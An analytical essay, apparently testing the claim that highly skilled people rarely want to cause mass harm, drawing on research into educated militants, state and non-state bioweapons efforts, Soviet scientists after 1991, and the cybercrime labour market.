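The Palestinian data leave out volunteers whom the factions turned away, so they cannot confirm the model's prediction that volunteers are less educated than the population. Records of foreigners who joined Islamic State in 2013 and 2014 are closer to data on volunteers, because they describe people as they joined. According to a World Bank blog post, these recruits had more schooling than the average man in their home countries. University education was relatively common among those who wanted to be administrators, and secondary education among those who wanted to be suicide fighters.

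This is evidence against the model, but it isn't decisive. Foreign recruits had to reach Syria to appear in the records, which took money and some competence, so the records may miss many poorer people who wanted to go.

Jobs still seem to have mattered. *Unemployment and Violent Extremism* (2018), a World Bank working paper, used unemployment rates by education level in each country and found that a lack of economic opportunity helped explain who joined, especially in countries near Syria. Both findings could be true, since educated people may take more interest in political causes, including violent ones, but be less likely to join if they have work.

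### The engineers

Gambetta and Hertog had the field of study for 178 of the university-educated militants. Of these, 78 (44 percent) had studied engineering and 34 had studied Islam, the next most common subject. Among male students in the same countries, about 18 percent studied engineering. The researchers describe engineers as three to four times as common as expected, but that is a ratio of odds. Comparing the percentages directly gives a ratio of nearly two and a half. The excess is large by either measure and appeared in groups that had developed independently of each other, although only a minute fraction of all engineers are militants. An updated count in their 2016 book gave almost the same share, 93 out of 207, according to Marginal Revolution's *Engineers of Jihad* (2016).

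Gambetta and Hertog rejected the explanation that terrorist groups need people who can build bombs. They looked for evidence that groups chose recruits for their technical skill and found none. Personal trust seemed to count for more. A few specialists usually make a group's bombs, so the need for bomb makers doesn't explain most of the engineers. In Hamas, many engineers held senior management posts with no technical duties. Most attacks used fairly simple technology, and groups with few engineers, such as the IRA and the Saudi insurgents of 2003 and 2004, were no less destructive. A review of the later book, also titled *Engineers of Jihad*, reports that Gambetta and Hertog rejected this explanation again using a sample of almost 850 radicals.

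Gambetta and Hertog make a good case that a need for bomb-makers was not the main reason, but recruiters may still have wanted able people in general. They cite a jihadist training manual that lists patience, discipline and intelligence as desired qualities, and a British intelligence dossier that described recruiters seeking out students with technical and professional qualifications. But a preference for able people would not favor engineers over doctors, since medicine is also hard to get into. Among nonviolent Islamists, people with degrees in medicine, pharmacology or basic science outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59, while among violent ones, engineers outnumbered them by 78 to 23.

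Gambetta and Hertog's own explanation combines blocked careers with a certain mindset. Engineering was very prestigious in the Middle East, and governments told engineers they would modernize their countries. Then development stalled, oil prices collapsed after 1982, and many ambitious graduates found the good jobs didn't exist or went to people with connections.

Engineers could easily find work in Saudi Arabia, and only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose degree subject the researchers knew were engineers. Of the 25 people involved in the September 11 attacks, only one of the 15 Saudis was an engineer, compared with seven of the ten non-Saudis. Graduates also had better prospects in Western countries, where the researchers could identify only 33 people with any higher education among 265 Islamist attackers and plotters. However, they had no information on schooling for most of the 265,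 and assumed that most of these people had no degree.

This is some of the best evidence that skilled people without good jobs are more dangerous than equally skilled people who have them, but it doesn't show that opportunity cost is the reason. An engineer who cannot find engineering work has less to lose, but he also has a grievance, and the grievance may matter more. The Saudi comparison also rests on few people, and Saudi militants may simply have come from more religious circles, since several had religious degrees.

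Blocked careers cannot explain everything, because engineers were also common among the few graduates in the Western sample, accounting for 13 of the 22 whose subject was known. Cherif (2016) highlights a contrast from the later book that blocked careers cannot easily explain either. Engineers made up 38 percent of the educated fighters in Hamas but only 11.7 percent in its secular rival Fatah, although both recruited from the same economy.

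Gambetta and Hertog think that engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers, and that radical Islamism appeals to the same taste. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of the male engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11 percent of the social scientists. Undergraduates showed the same ranking in an earlier survey, which suggests that people with these views are more likely to choose engineering. Engineers were almost absent from left-wing terrorist groups outside the Muslim world, though those groups had many graduates.

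American professors are very different from Egyptian militants, however. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates and not significantly further to the right, although a few more than expected were both religious and right-wing. Cherif also found the later book's surveys too limited. The mindset explanation fits the pattern of who joined which groups, but the direct evidence for it is weak.

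The doctors and scientists matter more than the engineers for the claim about virologists. They were not unusually common in the violent groups relative to their share of students. But graduates in general were so common there that even doctors were probably more common in these groups than in the population. Medical or scientific training did not reliably keep people out, and Aum Shinrikyo also had members who were trained scientists.

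### Does a high skill barrier explain it?

If an attack is hard enough, Amodei argues, whoever succeeds must be very able, even if able people are less likely to want to attack. This is a selection effect as well, but the difficulty of the task does the selecting. One formula covers both kinds:

able attackers ÷ other attackers = (N₁ ÷ N₂) × (m₁ ÷ m₂) × (s₁ ÷ s₂)

Here N is the number of people, m is the share of them who have the motive, and s is the chance that someone with the motive ends up among the attackers we observe. The subscript 1 stands for able people and 2 for everyone else.

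Suppose a country has 1 million able people and 9 million others. One able person in 100,000 has the motive to attack, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. Half of the able people who try a difficult attack succeed, but only one in 1,000 of the others do. The formula gives 1/9 × 1/10 × 500, or about 5.6 successful able attackers for each successful attacker from the other group. Roughly 85 percent of successful attackers are therefore able, even though able people are only a tenth as likely to have the motive. If the attack were so easy that both groups succeeded equally often, able people would make up about 1 percent of successful attackers.

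So Amodei's reasoning is sound, and the existence of educated terrorists neither refutes nor supports a negative correlation between ability and motive. If able people in the example were just as likely as others to have the motive, 98 percent of successful attackers would be able. Distinguishing 85 percent from 98 percent would require data on dozens of successful attacks of this difficulty, and there have been very few.

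The explanation also fits the Palestinian attackers badly. Suicide attacks took nerve and the ability to pass unnoticed, but not rare technical skill. The 157 also included people who failed, so success cannot explain why educated people were on the list. Either recruiters favored educated volunteers, as in Bueno de Mesquita's model, or educated people were more willing to attack, as the Islamic State records suggest. The second possibility would count against Amodei's claim, at least among people who join political movements.

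His argument is stronger for attacks that take little skill and require no recruitment. He expects most people who commit them to have less ability, and gives school shootings as an example. The Western plotters fit that expectation fairly well, since few seem to have been graduates and about a fifth had criminal backgrounds. But they also fit the view that Western graduates had better alternatives to terrorism.

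### People acting alone

These studies are mostly about people who worked with others. In a group, someone else can plan the attack, obtain the weapon and choose the target, so the attacker needs only some of the skills. The group can also keep up his resolve. Palestinian factions usually recruited suicide attackers only a few weeks before a mission, partly to give them less time to change their minds.

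A person acting alone must supply all the skill and resolve himself, but no recruiter can turn him down. If Bueno de Mesquita is right about who volunteers, lone attackers should look more like the 900 less educated volunteers in the example than the 50 people the group chose. The studies can't test this prediction or measure how often a skilled person with a private grievance and no group decides to act, which is the case that matters most for a virologist.

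The people terrorist groups reject matter for the argument about AI because they have the motive and may lack only the skill. Hamas's surplus of candidates suggests there can be many of them, at least during an uprising. But these candidates had volunteered for a particular struggle, with a group's support and approval, against targets the group had chosen. Nobody knows how many would have tried to kill large numbers of people on their own if they had been able to.

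## What have people with biological weapons expertise done with it?

Most people who have worked on biological weapons were employed by governments, which paid and promoted them. Few trained people are known to have used disease against anyone on their own initiative, though nobody has a complete list.

### When weapons work was the career

From the 1930s to 1945, doctors and scientists in Unit 731 of the Japanese army killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and spread disease among Chinese civilians. Their commander, Shiro Ishii, was an army doctor who recruited from leading universities. After the war, the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their data, and several of them rose to senior posts in Japanese medicine.

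The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. South Africa's apartheid government put a cardiologist, Wouter Basson, in charge of its chemical and biological program. The political scientist Jacques Hymans notes that this program developed assassination weapons that death squads used extensively (in the book review collection *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, by Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002, and he continued to treat heart patients.

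For people like these, opportunity cost pushed them toward weapons work. A Soviet biologist risked his career by turning it down and could expect to do well by accepting it. A career deters people only from actions that would end it, and which actions would do so depends on what employers and the law tolerate. Unit 731 also counts against Schneier's idea that years of training instill a moral code, because its doctors had that training.

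Amodei's claim is about people acting on their own, so state programs don't refute it. But most of the relevant skill was in those programs, and their history is the best evidence of how hard it was to acquire and pass on.

### Why the expertise was hard to move

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, compared the bioweapons programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programs. Her main finding is that a lack of knowledge held these programs back more than a lack of materials did, and that much of the knowledge they needed was tacit.

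In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes several forms of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not be aware of having it. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, because no member had all of it. Some lies in the habits of an organization, such as how it divides work and whether people feel able to report problems.

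Her clearest example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there were professionals with a state budget, but they could not make the weapon until some of its designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years, which brought the whole transfer to five.

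Civilian science has similar problems. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, cites an influenza study that took a large team ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The published paper was eight pages long and could not include most of what the team had learned.

Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, criticizes official threat assessments in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). According to Egert, she argues that they give most weight to technical factors and neglect the social conditions that make technology work. An analyst who counts laboratories and published papers tends to overestimate what a group can do with them.

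George Mason University (2024), summarizing an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents doesn't easily become weapons expertise. If so, Amodei's virologist is less dangerous than he supposes. Losing her job would leave her with less to lose, but it would also take away the laboratory and experienced colleagues that provide part of her ability to do harm.

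Bad management raised the skill barrier. Iraq's program began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with loyal members of the ruling party. Hymans concludes that the governments and terrorist groups that most want weapons of mass destruction are the least likely to succeed, because they routinely violate the norms of scientific work. This is a negative correlation between motive and ability, but among organizations rather than individuals. It comes from fear, secrecy and favoritism, and would exist even if scientists had no careers to lose.

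Hymans also makes the serious criticism that the book never defines success. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed dozens of people and, in his view, could have killed tens of thousands. Yet the Soviets struggled for years afterward to produce the battlefield weapon they wanted. A program that fails to meet its military goals may still be able to kill many civilians, so the long record of such failures is only partly reassuring.

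Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects written advice from AI to run into the same difficulty as written instructions from a Russian institute. Researchers can test this prediction in trials with novices.

### What lists of past cases record

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, gathered every publicly reported case he could find of people using, acquiring, threatening to use or showing an interest in biological agents, and later extended the list to cover the whole twentieth century. He could confirm 180 cases that did not involve a state. He classified people with political, religious or other ideological aims as terrorists, and those who wanted money, revenge or something else personal as criminals.

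| Training of those involved | Terrorist cases | Criminal cases | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific or medical** | 4 | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| **None known** | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| **No information** | 17 | 15 | 89 | 121 |

In 23 of the 59 cases for which Carus had information, or 39 percent, someone involved had scientific or medical training. But 91 of the cases without this information were anthrax threats, most of them hoaxes, and he thinks people without technical skill probably made them. Counting those 91 cases as untrained lowers the share to 15 percent.

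Trained people are heavily overrepresented in the 180 cases. Physicians or microbiologists with doctorates took part in at least 16 of them, about 9 percent, but make up less than 1 percent of the population. Someone who wants to kill a relative is likely to use a method he knows, and a doctor may think of a disease where a farmer would think of a shotgun, so the overrepresentation doesn't mean that doctors are more likely to murder. Finding out whether they murder less often than other people would require counting murders of every kind.

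Carus's list also leaves out health workers who poisoned patients with substances in ordinary medical use, partly because there seemed to be so many of them that they would distort the figures. They matter for the argument about careers because they had jobs, and the jobs gave them access to victims. Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who killed with an ordinary painkiller, murdered at least 215 patients while running a respected practice, according to a public inquiry. He had a great deal to lose, but no one stopped him for more than twenty years.

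Carus found evidence that the perpetrators had obtained an agent in only six of the 36 cases where they had no known training, and they used it in only one. He also found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties but lacked the means. This supports one of Amodei's more modest claims, that a lack of skill is holding some people back, although the list can't show how many.

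Sometimes one person had the motive and another had the expertise. Carus describes two murders, in Russia in 1910 and in India in 1933, in which a man who wanted a relative dead enlisted a doctor to provide the expertise. Someone buying an expert's help has to offer more than the expert expects to lose by putting their career at risk. Groups of two to four people generally had one member with technical skill, while the others directed or supported the work.

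More recent data are even less complete. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of 541 people outside government who used or sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons between 1932 and 2024. The education of 393 of them is unknown. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, and 43 had gone no further than high school.

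People with postgraduate education make up 36 percent of those whose education is known, but they could be as few as 10 percent of the total. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because a newspaper is more likely to mention that a suspect has a doctorate than that he doesn't. Binder concludes that the people in these databases generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Twelve people in the database each killed five or more victims, 203 in all. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

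Binder also found that sophisticated attempts to obtain or use biological agents were extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access. These criminals tended to have, or know someone who had, the sort of position that is supposed to restrain people, which doesn't fit the picture of a skilled fanatic outside society.

A separate study suggests that employment matters a little. Guarrieri and Meisel compared extremists who had pursued chemical or biological agents with extremists who had not. Those who were jobless or students were more likely to have pursued them than those with jobs. Having less to lose could explain this for the jobless, but less well for students, since many of them have good prospects. Both groups have free time and no employer watching them. Some of the jobless may also have lost their jobs because of their extremism. Guarrieri and Meisel detected no effect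 of education, but their sample was small and they could easily have missed a modest one.

These lists don't show how often experts attack compared with other people, because that also depends on how many people had the relevant skill in each period and how many attacks went unnoticed. Two much better documented cases show how a career can fail to restrain someone.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had given up their careers before the group asked them to kill. Shoko Asahara, who founded the group as a yoga school in Tokyo in the 1980s, attracted many well-educated followers. Hideo Murai, who became its chief scientist, left a research job at Kobe Steel. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, left a government hospital. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological work, had been a graduate student in biology at Kyoto University.

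Full-time members gave the group their possessions, cut ties with their families and lived in its communes. In terms of Ehrlich's rule, this left lawful work with almost no value to them. But when they joined, they were choosing a religious life over an ordinary career, and mass murder was not part of that choice. The prospect of losing a career may have kept many others from joining, but it could do little to restrain members who had already given theirs up.

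Aum also offered them new careers. Asahara organized the group into ministries, like a government, and put Murai in charge of science and Endo in charge of health. He taught that killing people could benefit their souls, which for a believer removes the main reason not to kill. Aum had also murdered some followers who disobeyed or tried to leave, so by the time of the attacks, refusing could be worse for a member than taking part.

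The group's members no longer had outside colleagues who might have noticed something. According to Carus, there is no evidence that Japanese authorities knew about the biological program before the 1995 subway attack, and American intelligence agencies knew nothing about the group's activities.

Aum tried several times to carry out biological attacks and is not known to have killed anyone with them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this failure largely to how the group was organized. It chose people for loyalty over scientific skill, and its leaders made research decisions in an atmosphere of fear and violence. When it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area to avoid attention, it lost some of the tacit knowledge it had built up. According to Commentary's *Learning to Love Anthrax*, the security scholar Christian Enemark similarly thinks that a paranoid cult prone to fantasy is poorly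 suited to making sound scientific decisions.

Asahara wondered whether American talk of biological weapons being easy to make was disinformation meant to lure terrorist groups into wasting their time.

Aum's failure is good evidence that money, determination and educated members were not enough, but weaker evidence about what a specialist could do, because Endo had been a student and had never worked in a weapons program. The group's chemists did produce sarin. Aum also had a large following in Russia in the early 1990s, when weapons scientists there were desperate for money, but no public evidence shows that it hired an experienced one for its biological work.

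### Bruce Ivins

Ivins, by contrast, had a career in the relevant field, having worked since 1980 at the US Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he helped develop anthrax vaccines. In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax reached news organizations and the offices of two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as the Justice Department was preparing to charge him. In 2010 the department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case.

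No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The genetic results were consistent with the anthrax coming from a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove it. The council did not assess the rest of the case, such as his emails and late hours in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before clearing him, and the government paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

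If the Justice Department was right, Ivins risked a career of more than twenty years, his family's good opinion and his freedom. Under the department's theory, his career didn't restrain him because he attacked partly to protect it. The vaccine program to which he had devoted much of his working life was in trouble, and an anthrax attack would make it seem vital. The program did revive after the letters.

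Ehrlich's rule allows for this, since someone who thinks a crime will save his job may give up nothing unless he is caught. Ivins also had reason to think he could avoid being caught. The FBI consulted him as an expert during the investigation and took years to settle on him as the main suspect.

Long training and official screening had not excluded him either. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. People with serious problems can evidently complete a doctorate and work productively for decades, so training is a weaker filter than it looks.

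The profession is so small that one attacker can amount to a high rate. If 5,000 Americans had comparable skill and access, for example, one attacker among them would be twice the rate of one in 10,000 assumed for the imaginary country earlier. A rate based on a single disputed case could be far too high or far too low. But the example shows that experts can be safer than other people only if almost none of them become attackers.

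### When the Soviet salaries disappeared

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons experts lost their pay and career prospects but kept most of their knowledge. If good careers were the main safeguard against misuse, this should have been a very dangerous period.

Ganguli (2011) reports in *Saving Soviet Science* that some scientists earned $7 a month and others as little as 20 cents, and that many went for long periods without a salary. By 1993, the number of researchers had fallen by 31 percent in industry and about 35 percent in higher education, but by only 6.5 percent in the prestigious Academy of Sciences. According to Graham and Dezhina (2002), many leading scientists moved to posts abroad, and thousands of others left science altogether.

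The physicist Roald Sagdeev called for Western aid in *Sos! Save Our Science!* (1992), arguing that it would bring returns in knowledge and help secure democracy. Western governments had another reason to help, since they feared that experts would go to work for hostile states or terrorists, or sell their knowledge without leaving home.

The New York Times reported in 1998 that Iran had offered former Soviet weapons biologists as much as $5,000 a month. Most of those who described such offers to the newspaper said they had refused, though at least five scientists had gone to work in Iran. Those who refused had hardly any lawful income to protect. They may have been thinking of their country, their families, the security services or their own consciences. However, scientists who had accepted would have been less likely to tell a reporter.

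No former Soviet weapons scientist is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack after losing his pay, but this is weak evidence that experts wouldn't do so. At the same rate of one in 10,000, a group of 10,000 experts would include only one person who wanted to kill large numbers of people, and he would also have lost the team and equipment that made him capable of it. Poverty is a reason to sell knowledge, not to start an epidemic, so the Soviet collapse is much better evidence of how well experts resist buyers than of whether they would turn to murder.

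The International Science and Technology Center was the main international attempt to keep weapons experts from selling their skills. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it began work in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists directly to do civilian research, often alongside their existing jobs. In effect, it tried to restore the opportunity cost of selling their skills. Russia later withdrew, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

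Auditors could check whether the center's scientists did the research it paid for, but not whether the payments had kept anyone from selling weapons knowledge. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for the US Congress, reported in 2001 that the State Department lacked complete information on the number of senior weapons scientists and where they worked. The department also had no access to scientists at important institutes under the Russian defense ministry, who may have been the ones it most needed to reach. Scientists who spent part of the week on a civilian project could also spend the rest of it on other work.

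A later audit of a similar US Department of Energy program found that the money often went to the wrong people. Of the roughly 6,450 scientists on the projects that the auditors examined in 2007, more than half did not claim any weapons experience. Paying scientists without such experience may have been good for science, but it could do little to stop weapons knowledge from spreading.

The best study of whether money kept Soviet scientists in their profession covers a private program that the financier George Soros began in 1993. The program gave $500 each, about a year's pay at the time, to scientists who had published at least three papers in recognized journals since 1988. More than 28,000 scientists received grants, according to the published version of the study (Ganguli 2017).

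The cutoff let Ganguli compare scientists who were almost identical. For example, a physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 qualified for a grant, but a physicist whose older paper came out in 1987 did not. A one-year difference in timing has little to do with talent, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the money. Her analysis also accounted for scientists who qualified but didn't apply.

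For scientists near the cutoff, a grant more than doubled the number of papers they published and made them more likely to stay in science. In the 2011 version, the effect on staying was strongest outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other sources of income. The grants seem to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. These results support the idea that prospects affect what skilled people do, and suggest that a small sum can keep someone in a lawful profession when pay has fallen to almost nothing.

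Ganguli's results don't show that the grants reduced the spread of weapons knowledge, which she did not measure. The recipients were mostly basic researchers who published openly, not weapons specialists. She counted people as having stayed in science if they kept publishing. A biologist who took a secret job in a foreign weapons program would look the same in her data as one who went into business, and one who sold his knowledge while still publishing would count as having stayed.

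## When do skilled programmers turn to cybercrime?

The Soviet collapse also left many programmers and mathematicians without good jobs. They needed much less than a weapons biologist did to turn their skills to crime, since they could rob people in richer countries from home with a computer and an internet connection. Cybercrime is the best-documented case of a skill with both a lawful and a criminal market, because someone who can find flaws in software can sell that skill to a bank, a security company or a gang of thieves. Most cybercriminals want money, which limits what we can learn from them about people who want to kill.

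### More talent than jobs

Sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus's *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025) draws on seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries and interviews with almost 250 people. He found an industry with managers, programmers and specialists in stealing data or moving money. Some of its firms have offices and look like small technology companies. In Eastern Europe, they recruit from the same talent pool as lawful companies, including people with advanced degrees.

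Lusthaus thinks unemployment and underemployment drive recruitment into cybercrime. Russia, Ukraine and some of their neighbors produce many excellent technical graduates, but a few large companies with ties to the state dominate the market, and people who want to start their own companies have trouble raising money. Some start criminal businesses instead, and programmers go to work for them. A former American investigator told Lusthaus that many of these people would have taken a lawful opportunity "in a heartbeat".

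In an earlier review, *Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (2024), Lusthaus gives four reasons for the region's importance: the shortage of jobs, good technical education, a large community of hackers (many of whom are not criminals), and corruption that leaves many cybercrimes unpoliced. Nigeria also has a poor economy and corruption but far fewer highly trained programmers, and its best-known cybercrimes are email scams that take little technical skill. Poverty and weak policing seem to be enough to produce online crime, while the supply of underused talent affects how sophisticated it becomes.

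Only 20 of the people Lusthaus interviewed were former cybercriminals. Most of the others were security professionals and investigators, who gave their opinions of other people's motives. Offenders may also prefer to blame a lack of jobs because it sounds better than greed. Without a systematic comparison, we cannot tell how much offenders' job prospects differed from those of equally skilled programmers in the same cities who stayed honest.

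Comparisons between countries are not much help yet. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 92 experts named the countries they considered the most significant sources of five kinds of cybercrime and rated each country's offenders for impact, professionalism and technical skill. Russia ranked first, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania, according to GovTech Review's *World-first 'Cybercrime Index' ranks countries by threat level* (2024).

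A lack of jobs doesn't easily explain why the United States ranks fourth, because American programmers are among the best paid in the world. But the index isn't adjusted for population, and it covers scams and money laundering as well as programming. Lusthaus lists turning stolen data into cash as the West's main specialty, along with some hacking. When the index came out, the University of Oxford (2024) said the researchers would now be able to test the theory that skilled people turn to cybercrime for lack of work.

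Other researchers have used the location of attacking computers instead. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* cites studies that linked corruption and good computing infrastructure to more attacks. Lusthaus objects that a criminal in Romania can attack through hijacked computers in the United States, so these studies may explain where the machines are rather than where the offenders live.

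### Why well-paid programming jobs didn't end it

*Lawless Cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025), a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes how the post-Soviet cybercrime industry grew. The Soviet Union had trained mathematically gifted children from an early age to compete with the West. In the 1990s, many technical specialists spent long periods without work or in jobs beneath their abilities. The police lacked resources, and some of the new countries had no adequate laws against computer crime until the 2000s. Hackers pirated software and stole credit card numbers, and in 2001 CarderPlanet, a forum based in Odesa, brought the card thieves together. Some of them bought expensive cars and flew to luxury resorts while millions of people around them were poor.

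All this fits the claim that skilled people turn to crime when they have little to lose, but that claim doesn't easily explain why cybercrime continued after foreign companies began outsourcing programming to the region in the 2000s. By 2022 the IT sector made up 3.5 percent of Ukraine's economy and between 5 and 6.5 percent of Belarus's, and IT salaries in both countries were often several times the average in other sectors. Yet victims of ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, paid $1.1 billion in 2023, a record at the time. Analysts had estimated in 2022 that at least 75 percent of ransomware revenue went to people linked to the Russian-speaking underground.

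The new jobs may still have kept many programmers out of cybercrime. Total ransom payments can rise without any increase in the number of criminals, and cryptocurrency had made large ransoms much easier to collect. Without outsourcing, cybercrime might have grown faster. The new jobs were also unevenly spread. In Russia, which ranks first in the index, IT made up only 1.2 to 3.2 percent of the economy, a smaller share than in Ukraine or Belarus. That fits the claim about careers, though three countries are far too few to establish a pattern.

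Programmers could also keep the new jobs and commit crimes in their spare time. Rodeheffer writes that hacking supplements the income of thousands of people in Russian-speaking countries, especially those with IT skills, whose salaries still lag behind Western ones. A smaller number live on cybercrime alone.

Suppose a programmer in Minsk could make an extra $12,000 a year by hacking in the evenings, and getting caught would cost him $150,000 in lost earnings and freedom. He would keep his salary while hacking, so his career deters him only if he thinks the yearly chance of getting caught is above 8 percent. If a better job doubled what he had to lose, a chance above 4 percent would be enough. If the real chance is 1 percent, he would need to have more than $1.2 million to lose before he stopped.

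On these figures, better pay does little to deter side work while the police pose little threat. It could still help in other ways, because a well-paid programmer needs the extra money less and perhaps has less time to earn it.

### Police who look away

In *The Role of Informal Workers in Online Economic Crime* (2021), the criminologist Masarah Paquet-Clouston reports interviews with 22 experts from several countries, most of whom had talked with people involved in cybercrime. The experts named a lack of lawful opportunities and a lack of deterrents among the influences on offenders. They said police in the victims' country had little reason to pursue a foreign hacker, because another country's force would make the arrest, which would not count toward their own results. Police where the hacker lived were less likely to investigate if he had no victims there. Some officers also took bribes.

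Russian cybercriminals have had more deliberate protection. According to Rodeheffer, the security services ignore some of what they do as long as they follow a "golden rule" not to attack Russia or other former Soviet countries. Some malicious software checks the keyboard settings and shuts itself down if it finds Russian or another language of the region. The group behind a program called Lurk broke the rule by stealing about $32 million in Russia, and the police eventually arrested its members.

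The golden rule helps to separate the effect of impunity from the effect of pay. A programmer's salary is the same whether he robs a bank in Moscow or one in Chicago, but the risk of arrest is very different. If that risk didn't matter to programmers who turn to crime, they would have little reason to spare Russian banks. Their caution shows that risk influences whom they rob, but we can't tell from it how many would give up crime altogether if robbing Americans became equally dangerous.

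Crime could also lead to a job with the state. Dmitry Dokuchaev broke into networks before Russia's security services arrested him. He then cooperated with them and eventually joined the FSB, the domestic security service. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with paying criminals to break into Yahoo accounts. The US Treasury has accused Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the group Evil Corp, of directly assisting the Russian government's hacking. His father-in-law is a veteran of the FSB's special forces.

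Harmful work could be part of a career for people like these, as for Soviet weapons biologists. But the state can withdraw its protection. A Russian court sentenced Dokuchaev to six years in prison for treason in 2019, and in late 2024 the authorities arrested Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware operator who had given press interviews. Rodeheffer suggests the authorities may be losing patience with ransomware gangs, or at least with those that seek publicity.

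### What criminals pay

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, collected 2,225 job advertisements and résumés posted on underground forums between January 2023 and June 2025. Its *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) gives average pay for several kinds of work.

| Role | What the person does | Share of vacancies | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reverse engineer** | Takes finished software apart to see how it works | Not given | Over $5,000 a month |
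| **Penetration tester** | Looks for ways into a network | 12% | $4,000 a month |
| **Developer** | Writes the tools for attacks | 17% | $2,000 a month |
| **Money launderer** | Hides where the money came from | 11% | About 20% of takings |
| **Carder** | Steals and uses payment card data | 6% | About 30% of takings |
| **Traffer** | Lures victims to fake or infected pages | 5% | About 50% of takings |

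Technical skill raises pay in crime, as it does in lawful work. In cybercrime, a reverse engineer earns at least two and a half times as much as an ordinary developer. In this respect, cybercrime is more like fraud than car theft. The most skilled people therefore have more to gain from it, although they also risk losing more.

Few American programmers would turn to cybercrime for the money. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, or roughly $11,000 a month, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about twice what criminals offer reverse engineers and more than five times the $2,000 a month they offer developers. In Ukraine and Belarus, where average wages have been very roughly $500 to $700 a month, an IT salary several times the average would be close to what criminals offer developers.

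If programmers there saw a serious risk of prison, criminal employers would presumably have to offer much more than lawful ones. The criminal jobs don't obviously pay more, which suggests that applicants think the risk is small or can't get the lawful jobs. It could also mean that the advertisements mainly attract weaker candidates or people who want to do the work on the side.

An advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire, and nobody knows how many of these people got the advertised pay. The most capable gangs may not advertise at all, since Lusthaus found that many experienced criminals prefer small closed groups and people they know in person. Kaspersky sells services that monitor these forums, so it has a commercial interest in the forums being seen as a threat. Its sample also includes some lawful jobs.

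The job seekers seem quite different from Amodei's virologist. Their median age was 24, and some were teenagers. Sixty-nine percent named no preferred field, which Kaspersky takes to mean that they would accept any paid work. Résumés outnumbered vacancies 55 percent to 45 percent, and the company attributes the surplus to global layoffs and an influx of younger candidates. Ruellan, Labrèche and Paquet-Clouston found that about half of the cybercrime forum users they studied were amateurs with little technical expertise, and about 4 percent were key experts.

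Lochner's research on aptitude scores suggests that young people who expect a good career can have a lot to lose from crime, but they may not think about that. One of the experts Paquet-Clouston interviewed described a boy who became interested in hacking after someone attacked him through a computer game. He joined other young hackers, became their leader and stole credit cards to buy gadgets he couldn't afford. A few years later he got a job in cybersecurity.

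### Drifting in and out

A cybercrime business also needs websites, translations and advertising, so some people work for criminals without doing anything illegal in itself. In *Entanglement*, Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022) looked for such people on a public internet marketing forum and found signs that many of its users had connections to cybercrime. An earlier SC Media report on the research, *Cybercrime is full of nine-to-fivers, short on masterminds*, gave a conservative estimate that 7 percent of those who posted during the periods studied were working as criminals. Many seemed to move in and out of crime like contractors looking for their next job.

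In her thesis, Paquet-Clouston studied a similar group of freelance and informal IT workers on an online labor platform. She borrowed the criminologist David Matza's idea of "drift", a period when people loosen their moral restraints without committing themselves to crime. She counted workers as drifters if their username also appeared on at least one post on a site devoted to crime, such as a forum for card thieves.

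On the labor platform, the drifters' behavior was hard to tell apart from that of other workers. They were fewer than one might have feared, and over nine years they tended to favor the ordinary platform over the criminal sites. So even among workers with unstable jobs and an easy way into crime, most seem to have stayed out. However, anyone who discussed crime under a different name on a criminal forum would not have counted as a drifter.

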